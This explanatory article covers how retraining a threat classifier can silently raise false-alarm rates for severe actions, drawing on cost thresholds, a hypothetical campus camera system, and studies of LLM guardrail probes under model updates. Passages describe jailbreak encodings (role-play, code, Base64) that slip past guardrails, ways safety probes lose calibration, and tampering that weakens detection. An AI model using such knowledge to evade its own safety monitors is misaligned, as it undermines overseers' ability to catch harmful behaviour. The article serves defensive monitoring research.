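# Keeping a learning threat classifier from lowering the bar for severe responses

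## Scores, thresholds and severe actions

A threat classifier is a computer program trained on past examples to separate dangerous inputs from harmless ones. The inputs can be camera images, card payments, files or messages to a chatbot. Many organisations connect the classifier directly to a response, often with nobody checking the evidence first. For example, a car brakes hard for a shape in the road, a bank locks an account after an odd payment, or a security system calls armed police to a building. Somebody chose how much evidence the system needs before it acts, and the engineers who update the classifier can change the effect of that setting without meaning to.

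### From an input to an action

The classifier gives each input a score, a number that is higher when the input looks more like a threat. A separate, much simpler step compares the score with a fixed number, the threshold, and the system acts if the score is at or above it. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) state the same rule in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, for detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent (software built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs). The detector scores the record of a finished session, and the session goes to an analyst if its score reaches the threshold.

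The threshold can be one part of a longer condition. For example, a bank might lock an account only if the score is above the threshold and the payment comes from a new device. The trigger is the complete condition for an action, including any other evidence or approval it requires.

All the learning happens in the scoring step. The threshold is a setting, and the software uses a default if nobody chooses one. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, a classifier that outputs probabilities labels something a threat by default when the probability is above 0.5. This default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand", according to the library's documentation.

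### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless events and 10 real threats, and 20 of the harmless events and 8 of the threats reach the threshold that triggers an action. The false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless events that reach the threshold, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate is the share of real threats that reach it, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Together, these two rates make up the threshold's operating point. Precision is the share of triggered actions that answer a real threat, here 8 out of 28, or 29%.

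Now keep the classifier and the threshold, and make threats ten times rarer, so that the same 10 threats arrive among 10,000 harmless events. Both rates stay where they were. But there are now 200 false alarms beside the 8 true ones, and precision drops to 4%. With π for the share of all inputs that are threats (the base rate), TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, the relation is:

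precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Researchers often report a different figure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. For example, suppose two threats score 0.9 and 0.6, and five harmless inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The threat scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs of one threat and one harmless input, so AUROC is 0.9. The calculation uses no threshold, and Google's developer documentation describes AUROC as independent of the threshold chosen.

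AUROC is a fair measure of how well a classifier ranks inputs but a poor guide to what happens when the system acts. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. Published tests rarely reveal this problem because they contain far too many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples.

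### The cost rule

Where should the threshold go? The standard answer starts from the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a particular input is a threat, C_FP the cost of acting wrongly and C_FN the cost of failing to act. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

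(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives the rule:

act when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) set this out for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008) derive it in the same steps in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 0.5. If failing to act is 99 times as bad as acting wrongly, the bar is 0.01, and the system should act on a faint suspicion. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. If acting wrongly is instead 99 times as bad as failing to act, the bar is 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99.

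C_FP and C_FN are both differences between the outcomes of acting and holding back. C_FP is how much worse it is to act when the input is harmless, and C_FN is how much worse it is to hold back when the threat is real. For a call to the police, C_FN is therefore only the harm the call would have prevented. If officers would arrive too late to help, C_FN is small even if the threat is severe, so the threshold for calling them is higher.

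The rule also explains why a severe action, meaning one whose harm is large or hard to reverse if it is mistaken, needs its own threshold. The threshold depends on the harm an action can do, which can differ greatly between actions that rely on the same classifier. A single threshold for writing a log entry and sending police would either send police out constantly or leave the log nearly empty. Doctors have used separate thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease, one at which a test becomes worth its risks and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that, in defending against impersonation, calling a customer back before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

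The same action can need different thresholds in different places. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the researchers set the detector to a 0.1% false-positive rate, which produced 2.18 false alerts a day. For a company that checks only the packages it uses, they set the rate to 10% to catch about 90% of malicious packages, which produced 1.24 false alerts a day. The company had fewer false alerts despite a false-positive rate a hundred times higher because it had far fewer packages to check.

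The cost rule requires p to be a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. *To do or not to do* (2021) states that the classifier must be calibrated, so that about 90% of all the inputs it scores at 0.9 really are threats. Ranking inputs in the right order is not enough. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that with overconfident probabilities, a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees any particular error rate. Checking calibration near 0.99 requires many examples of real threats, which most operators lack.

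Harmless inputs are plentiful, so a common approach is to store many of them (a calibration set), decide what share of them may trigger false alarms, and set the threshold at the score that only that share reaches. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková et al., 2024) describes using a threshold to control the false-positive rate as common practice in cybersecurity, where false positives can be extremely costly.

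### A campus camera system

In a hypothetical example, a university uses a classifier to score every event its campus cameras record for signs of an armed attack. There are 1,000 harmless events a day, and one event in 100,000 is a real threat, or about one threat every hundred days. The university sets four thresholds on the same score, each with its own false-positive rate.

| Action | False-positive rate | False actions |
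|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 10% | 100 a day |
| Alert a guard | 1% | 10 a day |
| Lock the doors | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| Call the police | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

A mistaken log entry does almost no harm, and a mistaken alert wastes a few minutes of a guard's time, but a mistaken police call can send armed officers to a student holding an umbrella.

Suppose the police threshold catches 60% of threats. Over 1,000 days, the campus sees about 10 real threats and calls the police for 6 of them. It also makes 100 false calls, so 6 of its 106 calls, or about 6%, are right.

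That figure is discouraging for a threshold that only one harmless event in 10,000 reaches, but it is typical when threats are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a similar case for a small computer network in which 2 log records in 100,000 belonged to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

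*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how selective a flag must be to be right half the time, measuring selectivity as the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, this ratio must be 99, and the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest reach roughly 2 to 6. The campus police threshold reaches 6,000, but with one threat in 100,000 events it would need about 100,000 for half its flags to be right.

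A 6% hit rate means about 100 false calls for every 6 correct ones. By the cost rule, that is justified only if failing to call is at least 17 times as bad as calling wrongly. Some universities might accept that ratio for an armed attack. A university that considered a false call 99 times as bad as a missed one could not justify calling the police on this score alone. The 6% is also an average, and an event that barely reaches the threshold is normally less likely to be a threat than one far above it.

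### Why operators update the classifier

The university has found four tolerable thresholds, but attackers will adapt if the classifier stays the same. Malware authors can often test a new file against the current classifier and alter it until it passes, so, as Bošanský and colleagues explain, the next wave of files depends on the current defence. They cite an earlier comparison in which the accuracy of one simple classifier fell from 97% to 75% over four years. The remedy is continual learning, which means updating a classifier with new data after it is put into use.

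Guardrails for chatbots are a current example. A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens messages to and from a language model, and a jailbreak is a message written to get a forbidden answer past such defences. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first measured how well a fixed guardrail detects unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known guardrail, caught 72% of 100 unsafe requests written in plain English. It caught 50% of the same requests when they were wrapped in a role-play template, 20% when they were hidden in computer code, and 12% when they were written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits.

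Yang and colleagues' own system, AdaptiveGuard, measures how far each incoming message lies from the messages it was trained on. An unusually distant message triggers a small update that teaches the guardrail to treat similar messages as unsafe. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new type of attack. When a single copy was trained on ten attack types in turn, it caught every test message of each type after training on that type.

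They also used 314 safe and 640 unsafe messages to check that the updates had not worsened its judgement of ordinary messages. The F1 score hardly changed, but F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate, so it does not show the false-positive rate separately. One extra false alarm among the 314 safe messages would also raise that rate by 0.3 percentage points, which is about thirty times the rate at which the campus calls the police. A test this coarse may be adequate for blocking a chat message, but it would be useless for the police threshold.

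*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most guardrails in use are still frozen at release, but the security company Sangfor has been retraining its own through a largely automatic system since April 2026. In two months, 15 new kinds of threat got past the guardrail, and the system closed the gap for 14 of them. This took 16 to 24 hours for each of the six threats the researchers studied in detail, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. AdaptiveGuard did badly on some of these threats because harmful requests in ordinary wording never looked unusual enough to trigger an update.

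Retraining can also reduce false alarms. Sangfor's guardrail blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages before it was updated for such messages. After the update, it blocked 1.7% of them and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. Freezing a classifier therefore doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate, because harmless inputs also change.

The campus has to update its classifier, but its thresholds may no longer be suitable after an update. The university chose the police threshold for one version of the classifier and one stream of events. If a new version gives higher scores to the same harmless events, weaker evidence is enough to trigger a police call. A change in the events can have the same effect without an update. If the false-positive rate at that threshold rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, false police calls would come every day instead of every ten days, though nobody at the university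 had agreed to it. Such a change is a silent lowering, meaning that a severe action becomes easier to trigger without a decision by anyone with authority over it. The university needs to prevent this while the classifier keeps learning about new attacks.

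## How a threshold can fall while its number stays the same

Suppose a system calls campus police when an event scores 3.72 or higher, and a retrained classifier adds 0.5 to every score. An event that used to score 3.22 now scores 3.72, so the system calls the police. The threshold is still set to 3.72, but the effect is the same as lowering it to 3.22 with the old classifier.

### What counts as a silent lowering

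A threshold has been silently lowered when a larger share of harmless inputs leads to a severe action and nobody with authority over that action accepted the increase. The increase is measured from the last false-positive rate that such a person accepted, because comparing each version of the classifier only with the one before would miss slow drift. For example, five updates that each raise the rate by 45% together multiply it by 6.4.

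The definition uses the false-positive rate because other figures can change just because the number of attacks changes. Police calls become more frequent if there are more attacks. Precision drops if there are fewer, and the university may then want a higher threshold, but a student with an umbrella is no more likely than before to meet armed officers. The rate is measured separately for each action. For police calls, it is the share of harmless events that end in a police call by any route, including through a trigger built for a milder response.

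A small rise in false police calls may be chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the campus expects three in thirty days, but it will get six or more in about one of every twelve thirty-day periods even if nothing has changed. An operator therefore has to specify in advance how large a rise counts as a real change.

The rate can rise in four ways:

| Cause | Campus example | Silent when |
|---|---|---|
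| Someone edits the number | A technician changes the police threshold from 3.72 to 3.22 | The technician has no authority over police calls |
| An update changes the scores | A retrained classifier adds 0.5 to every score | Nobody with that authority accepted the new false-alarm rate |
| The incoming population changes | A drama festival fills the campus with stage weapons | Nobody with that authority considered the new events |
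| A harsher action joins an old trigger | Guard alerts start going to the police as well | Whoever connected them has no authority over police calls |

A lower bar is easiest to trace when someone has edited the threshold, because the old and new numbers differ. Updating the classifier, for example by retraining it on the system's own past alarms, can shift the scores without changing the number. So can new cameras or a change in video compression.

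The false-positive rate can also rise without any change to the system, because the mix of harmless events changes. Suppose that during the festival 1% of harmless events involve a stage weapon, and 5% of those reach the police threshold. The overall false-positive rate goes from 0.01% to 0.06%. Real classifiers can also have much higher false-positive rates on some kinds of harmless input than on others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested four probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). With one unchanged threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. If users moved from ordinary questions to alarming but innocent ones, the false-positive rate could rise tenfold.

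A new population can also make a threshold too strict. Tsatsos set a second threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found a similar problem when measuring accuracy rather than false alarms. They studied a model that chooses between options and gives each a probability, and set its threshold on English text so that at least 95% of the decisions it made on its own would be correct. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 locales.

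Attaching a harsher action to an existing trigger can cause the largest jump in the false-positive rate for that action. The campus alerts a guard for 1% of harmless events. If an engineer forwards these alerts to the police, the false-positive rate for police calls rises from 0.01% to 1%, and the campus makes ten false calls a day instead of one every ten days. No score or threshold has changed, so tests of the classifier would not reveal the problem. The change may even happen outside the university, for example if the local police start sending armed officers in response to a door-lock signal that used to prompt a phone call.

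A change is not silent if the people responsible decided on it, even if it is unwise. Suppose a university's security board lowers the threshold for calling the police after an attack at a nearby campus, and publishes the number of false calls it expects. Students may object, but they know who made the decision and can ask for the reasons or press the board to reverse it. The board also had to weigh the extra false calls against the attacks it hopes to catch. When a threshold falls silently, nobody makes that judgement or answers for the result. If the board lowered the threshold in secret, the fault would be concealment, and comparing the false-alarm rate with the rate the board had approved would not reveal it.

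The board has to know what it is approving, so a board that approves a new classifier after seeing only its AUROC has not accepted a new rate of false police calls. If it later learns that the rate has risen and leaves it there, the lowering of the bar is no longer silent.

### What half a point does

How much adding 0.5 to every score raises the false-positive rate depends on how the harmless scores are distributed. If they initially follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold t has a false-positive rate of 1 − Φ(t) before the update and 1 − Φ(t − 0.5) after it, where Φ(x) is the share of that distribution below x.

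| Action | Threshold | Rate before | Rate after | Growth | False actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 1.28 | 10% | 21.7% | 2.2 times | 217 a day |
| Alert a guard | 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times | 34 a day |
| Lock the doors | 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times | 5 a day |
| Call the police | 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times | 2 every three days |

The rate for the most severe action grows by the largest factor because its threshold is the highest. A normal curve falls by a larger fraction with each step away from its centre, and there are over five times as many harmless events between 3.22 and 3.72 as there are above 3.72. For a high threshold t and a small shift δ, the rate grows by a factor of about e^(δt), which for the police threshold is e^(0.5 × 3.72), or 6.4. If the harmless scores thinned out exponentially instead, all four rates would grow by the same factor.

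Police calls also become less reliable. Suppose the scores of real threats have the same spread and an average of 3.97, so that 60% of them reach the police threshold before the update and 77% after it. Over 1,000 days, the campus goes from making about 6 correct calls and 100 false ones to about 8 correct and 643 false, and precision falls from about 6% to about 1%. The chance that an event that only just triggers a call is a real threat falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 750.

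### When the update also catches more threats

The engineers could fairly point out that their update raised the share of attacks caught from 60% to 77%. The university installed the system to stop attacks, and the board might have agreed to the change if somebody had asked. One could therefore question whether the update still counts as a silent lowering of the threshold.

But over 1,000 days, the update adds 543 false calls and fewer than two correct ones, or about 310 false calls for each additional attack caught. The original threshold produced about 17 false calls for each attack caught. Under the cost rule, the extra calls are worthwhile only if missing an attack is at least 310 times as bad as a false call. Some boards might believe that, but engineers who retrain a classifier have no authority to decide that for them. The update therefore counts as a silent lowering until the board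 accepts the new rate, even if the board would have agreed to it.

Engineers can check whether the classifier has improved by raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is back at 0.01% and then counting how many attacks it still catches. In this example, the threshold rises to 4.22 and detection returns to exactly 60%, so the whole gain came from the lower bar. If detection had stayed above 60%, the new classifier would be better at separating attacks from harmless events, and the university could have that benefit without any extra false calls.

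### Why AUROC misses the change

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example with two threats and five harmless inputs, the highest harmless score was 0.7, so a threshold of 0.75 gives no false alarms. If an update adds 0.1 to all seven scores, the harmless input that scored 0.7 now scores 0.8, and the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 20%. AUROC is still 0.9 because the order is the same. On the campus, AUROC stays at 0.9975 while false police calls increase sixfold.

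AUROC also gives almost no weight to the scores that matter for severe actions. It is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Thresholds with a false-positive rate below 0.01% occupy a strip of that area 0.0001 wide, so detection at those thresholds could fall from 60% to zero and reduce AUROC by less than 0.0001.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrates the problem on artificial scores. Shifting every score by the same amount left AUROC unchanged, while accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Varshney also weakened the signal, so that noise hid more of the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, and this changed AUROC by up to 0.13. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal, so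 the two problems need different repairs. Because Varshney constructed both cases, the experiment does not show how often either occurs in practice.

A high AUROC can be misleading even when nothing has changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that monitor language models and found AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. With thresholds set in advance to allow at most 5% false alarms, the probes caught only 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect. On another benchmark, Gao had 23 independent harmless examples, too few to establish a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm rate.

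### Sixteen model updates and a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to a guardrail when its underlying language model changes. Their guardrail was a probe fitted to one public model using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. They set its threshold so that 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it. They then replaced the model with a successor, kept the probe and threshold, and scored the same prompts again. They did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, which gave 18 results, or "cells".

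The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and fell by more than half in one. In the other seven it stayed between those limits. The largest rise came when Mistral-7B v0.1 changed from a base model, trained only to continue text, to an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. The false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058. In no other cell did AUROC move by more than that. These are six of the 18 cells:

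| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.9170 to 0.9112 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% to 68% | 0.9199 to 0.9213 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.9730 to 0.9760 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% to 57% | 0.9163 to 0.9161 |
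| Tulu-3-8B, one later training step | 0.78 | 83% to 78% | 0.9866 to 0.9859 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.9776 to 0.9733 |

Shire and Kim averaged each multiple over 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts, so the largest is 17.4 rather than 15.12 divided by 1.01. The rate changed more in four of the 18 cells than in the invented campus update, which multiplied the rate at the 1% threshold by 3.4. The half-point shift is therefore well within the range of real updates.

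Like the student with an umbrella, some of the requests that set off the new false alarms were harmless. XSTest is a set of test prompts that includes 250 safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). At one middle layer of the Mistral model, the probe flagged 5.3% of these requests before the update and 48.0% after.

The true-positive rate rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled. After the Mistral update, the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%. When Shire and Kim moved the threshold to bring false alarms back to 1%, it caught 35%. All of the apparent gain came from the lower bar, and the updated model was slightly worse for this purpose. In most of the other cells where they reset the threshold this way, detection stayed close to or above its original level.

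Shire and Kim also repeated the measurement with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. In all ten cells, the rate had grown by a larger factor at the 1% threshold than at the 5% threshold. For the Mistral update, it grew 17.4-fold at the 1% threshold and 5.2-fold at the 5% threshold. This agrees with the campus arithmetic, in which the rarest action grows most, although they did not test a threshold set for a rate as low as 0.01%.

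Flagging a chat message is a mild action, so none of these cells shows an unnoticed drop in the threshold for a severe one. But a company could use the same kind of score to close accounts or report users to the police, and the scores would move in the same way.

### The difference between the two phases

The rate at least doubled in eight of nine cells in the study's first phase but only two of nine in its second. All first-phase updates started from base models, and most turned them into instruct models. Nearly all second-phase updates replaced one instruct model with another. One possible explanation is that turning a base model into an assistant disturbs a threshold more than later updates do.

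The study can't establish that, because the prompt format and the method of choosing updates changed along with the kind of update, and any of the three could explain the difference. In the first phase, the probe read the bare text of each prompt. In the second, instruct models received each prompt in their usual chat format, with markers around the user's message. Shire and Kim also chose the second-phase updates by a rule they had recorded before seeing any of the results, but they had no such rule for the first phase.

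The choice of which activations a probe uses can even reverse the direction of the change. In the main second-phase results, the probe averaged activations over the user's message, and the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiplied the false-positive rate by 2.3. Shire and Kim also tried a probe that used only the last position in the formatted prompt. With that probe, the same update multiplied the rate by just under 0.5. It was one of three second-phase updates that cut the rate by more than half, and none doubled it. An operator therefore has to measure the classifier in use, because a published result for the same update may show a change in the opposite direction.

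In the main results, only the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 made the probe much more permissive. False alarms fell to about an eighteenth of their former rate, but detection fell from 74% to 37%. If the campus classifier changed like this, the university would probably be pleased with so few false police calls and might not notice that it was missing most attacks. Here the threshold effectively rose, but the cause is the same as when it silently falls, and AUROC is just as poor at revealing it.

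### How the harmless scores move

A simple calculation accounts for most of these changes. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores before an update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same figures afterwards. Shire and Kim's two-moment model gives each harmless prompt a predicted new score:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

It then counts how many of the predicted scores reach the old threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 second-phase combinations of update and model layer, but many of those had hardly changed and so were easy to predict. Among the 22 that had moved, the result was this close in 77%. Because the method uses scores measured after the update, it can only explain changes that have already happened.

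The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. When Shire and Kim accounted only for the change in the average, their calculation came within a factor of 1.5 in only 41% of the 22 combinations that had moved. The campus example, which shifts every score equally, is simpler than most real updates. If the campus update also widened the spread by 10%, the false-positive rate for police calls would be about 0.17%, or 17 times the original rate, instead of 0.064%. Widening the spread by 10% without shifting the scores would multiply false police calls by 3.6 but false log entries by only 1.2.

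Training a model to be safer can move the scores a long way. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on different kinds of data and checked the false-positive rate at many of its layers. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, it was 21 times its target. Shire and Kim think safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, but they have not shown that this caused the errors. The largest errors came after the shortest training runs. They trained only once on each dataset, so another run might give different figures.

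### Checks that find the change

Engineers often check whether an update has damaged a classifier by looking for a fall in AUROC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and treated a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable. By these criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells had a problem.

For a larger test, Shire and Kim took the first-phase results at many layers of each model, which gave 156 combinations of update and layer. They called a combination damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved. A rule based on Duan's two criteria found 1.9% of the damaged combinations.

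They compared it with a check that estimates the false-positive rate directly from stored harmless prompts. It needs no labelled examples of new threats. The engineers score the stored prompts with the old and new models and work out the average and standard deviation each time. Treating both sets of scores as normal curves, they then estimate how much the share above the threshold T has changed:

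ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

A ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5 raises a warning. This check found 91.8% of the damaged combinations and cleared 89.8% of the others. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after the update worked about as well, finding 93.6% and clearing 88.6%. A standard statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores found 96.6% but cleared only 54.3%, because scores can change in ways that hardly affect the threshold.

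These are good results for a check that only requires running old prompts through a new model. But they come from open models with at most 9 billion parameters and from a 1% false-alarm target. Shire and Kim set their first-phase thresholds with 1,000 harmless prompts, about ten of which reached the threshold. The campus would need 100,000 stored harmless events, or a hundred days of recordings, to have ten above the police threshold.

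### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair uses the same stored prompts. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 of them with the updated model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% reached. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of its target. Detection after the repair depends on how well the updated model separates harmful from harmless prompts, so the true-positive rate may not return to its old level.

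Repairs based on live traffic were less dependable because the number of threats in it is unknown. One method sets the threshold so that the same share of recent traffic exceeds it before and after the update. This worked while 1% of the traffic was harmful. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the method raised the threshold so far that the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. With this method, a series of attacks on the campus would make the system less likely to call the police.

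Another method recalculated the average and spread of the activations that the probe reads, using traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful. The probe had used averages from a training set that was half harmful. The mismatch left the false-positive rate at 5 to 24 times its target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells.

Shire and Kim also found that someone who can tamper with an update or the stored prompts can weaken detection, sometimes without triggering these checks.

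### Probes that stop ranking well

Some updates damage the ranking itself, and that damage shows up in AUROC. Duan trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, private information and other safety concerns, then altered the models in twelve ways. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in AUROC in 43% to 54% of the tests, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven below 0.70. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a big drop in at most 3.3% of tests. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of tests.

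New probes that Duan trained on a sample of the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The models usually still represented the difference between harmful and harmless inputs, but in a way that the old probes could not detect properly.

When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral, AUROC fell much less, by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 for the same fine-tuning method in Duan's tests. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, so there is no way to tell which of these mattered. Together they suggest that an operator should check both the ranking and the false-positive rate, because either can get worse while the other still looks acceptable.

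Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a more severe failure by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers a safety classifier reads. Performance collapsed once the noise reached about 1% to 2%. At the highest noise level they tried, only 36% of the classifier's high-confidence predictions were correct. Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier in that state, because a high score no longer indicates a likely threat.

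In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to make probes less sensitive to updates. They described each input by how closely its activations resemble those of a fixed set of reference examples. After fine-tuning, probes that used these comparisons kept more of their AUROC than ordinary probes did. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between different models, however, the losses at a 10% false-positive rate were larger than AUROC suggested.

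Duan's preferred repair has a similar weakness. It compares the old and new models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts, then uses that comparison to convert new activations back into the old form before they reach the probe. In Duan's test, it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70 for all 111 damaged probes. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair on their 18 cells and on nine fine-tuned copies of the Mistral model. AUROC stayed healthy throughout, but the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other. An operator who repairs a classifier this way still has to measure how many harmless inputs reach the threshold.

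## How retraining on past decisions raises false alarms

Resetting a threshold with stored harmless inputs works only if those inputs are harmless and correctly labeled. The easiest source of new labels is the system's own history, because every alarm leaves a record. If some of those records list a harmless event as a threat, retraining on them can raise the false-positive rate, yet the operator's own figures may show an improvement.

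### How a false alarm becomes a training label

Suppose the campus classifier scores a student carrying an umbrella above the threshold for calling the police. Officers arrive, find the umbrella and leave. The incident is logged as an "armed response", and the engineers who prepare the next training set label every armed response as an attack. The next version of the classifier trains on the mislabeled clip of the student and gives higher scores to other people carrying long, dark objects. More of them reach the threshold, and the extra police calls add more wrong labels to the training data for the version after that.

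The umbrella label is wrong because the log records the response instead of what the officers found. A response can also change what happens, and the resulting error is harder to notice. Adam, Chang and colleagues give an example in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). A model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors trust it and switch to palliative care, which relieves pain without trying to cure, and the patient dies. Checking the record would not reveal the mistake, because the patient did die.

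Mistakes in the other direction don't cancel this out. If the model wrongly predicts that a dying patient will survive, the patient receives treatment and dies anyway, so the label is correct. Only false alarms create wrong labels here, and they all teach the model to raise more.

Meanwhile, the log can make the system look more accurate than it is. Over 1,000 days, the original campus system makes 6 correct police calls and 100 false ones, and it misses 4 attacks, so it catches 60% of attacks. If the log counts every call as an attack, the system appears to have caught 106 of 110 attacks, or 96%, with no false alarms.

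### A simulation with hospital records

Adam and colleagues simulated the loop with 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10% of patients died. They trained models to predict death and set each model's threshold so that it flagged 20% of survivors (a false-positive rate of 0.2). They then updated the models with batches of later records. Whenever a model flagged a survivor, they changed that patient's label to a death before the update. They kept the true labels on the test records so they could measure the real false-positive rate.

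This is a severe test because the first batch contains more false deaths than real ones. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive, and the model wrongly flags 180 of the survivors as deaths.

With logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, the false-positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates. AUROC stayed level because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the loop also damaged the ranking, so AUROC did not stay level.

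Adam and colleagues give exact rates for a smaller experiment with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. They left the threshold at its original number and recorded the false-positive rate at the point where a statistical test detected the loop:

| Starting false-positive rate | Rate at detection, 100 training records | Rate at detection, 1,000 training records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.4% | 5.1% |
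| 10% | 26.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 45.6% | 19.2% |

The models with 100 training records went wrong after 30 or 40 new patients. The models with 1,000 hardly changed, which Adam and colleagues attribute to the larger number of correct labels. Two of those three runs ended after 20 and 60 new patients, so the loop had little time to do damage, but the run that started at 5% lasted for 440. A large number of correct labels therefore seems to protect a model, at least for a while.

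The statistical test checks whether the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged rose suddenly after doctors started using it. Such a rise looks like success but is a warning sign. On the campus, the equivalent share would jump from 60% to 96%.

### Why resetting the threshold did not help

In their main experiments, Adam and colleagues chose a new threshold after every update, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.2. The real rate rose anyway because they used the contaminated labels to choose the threshold.

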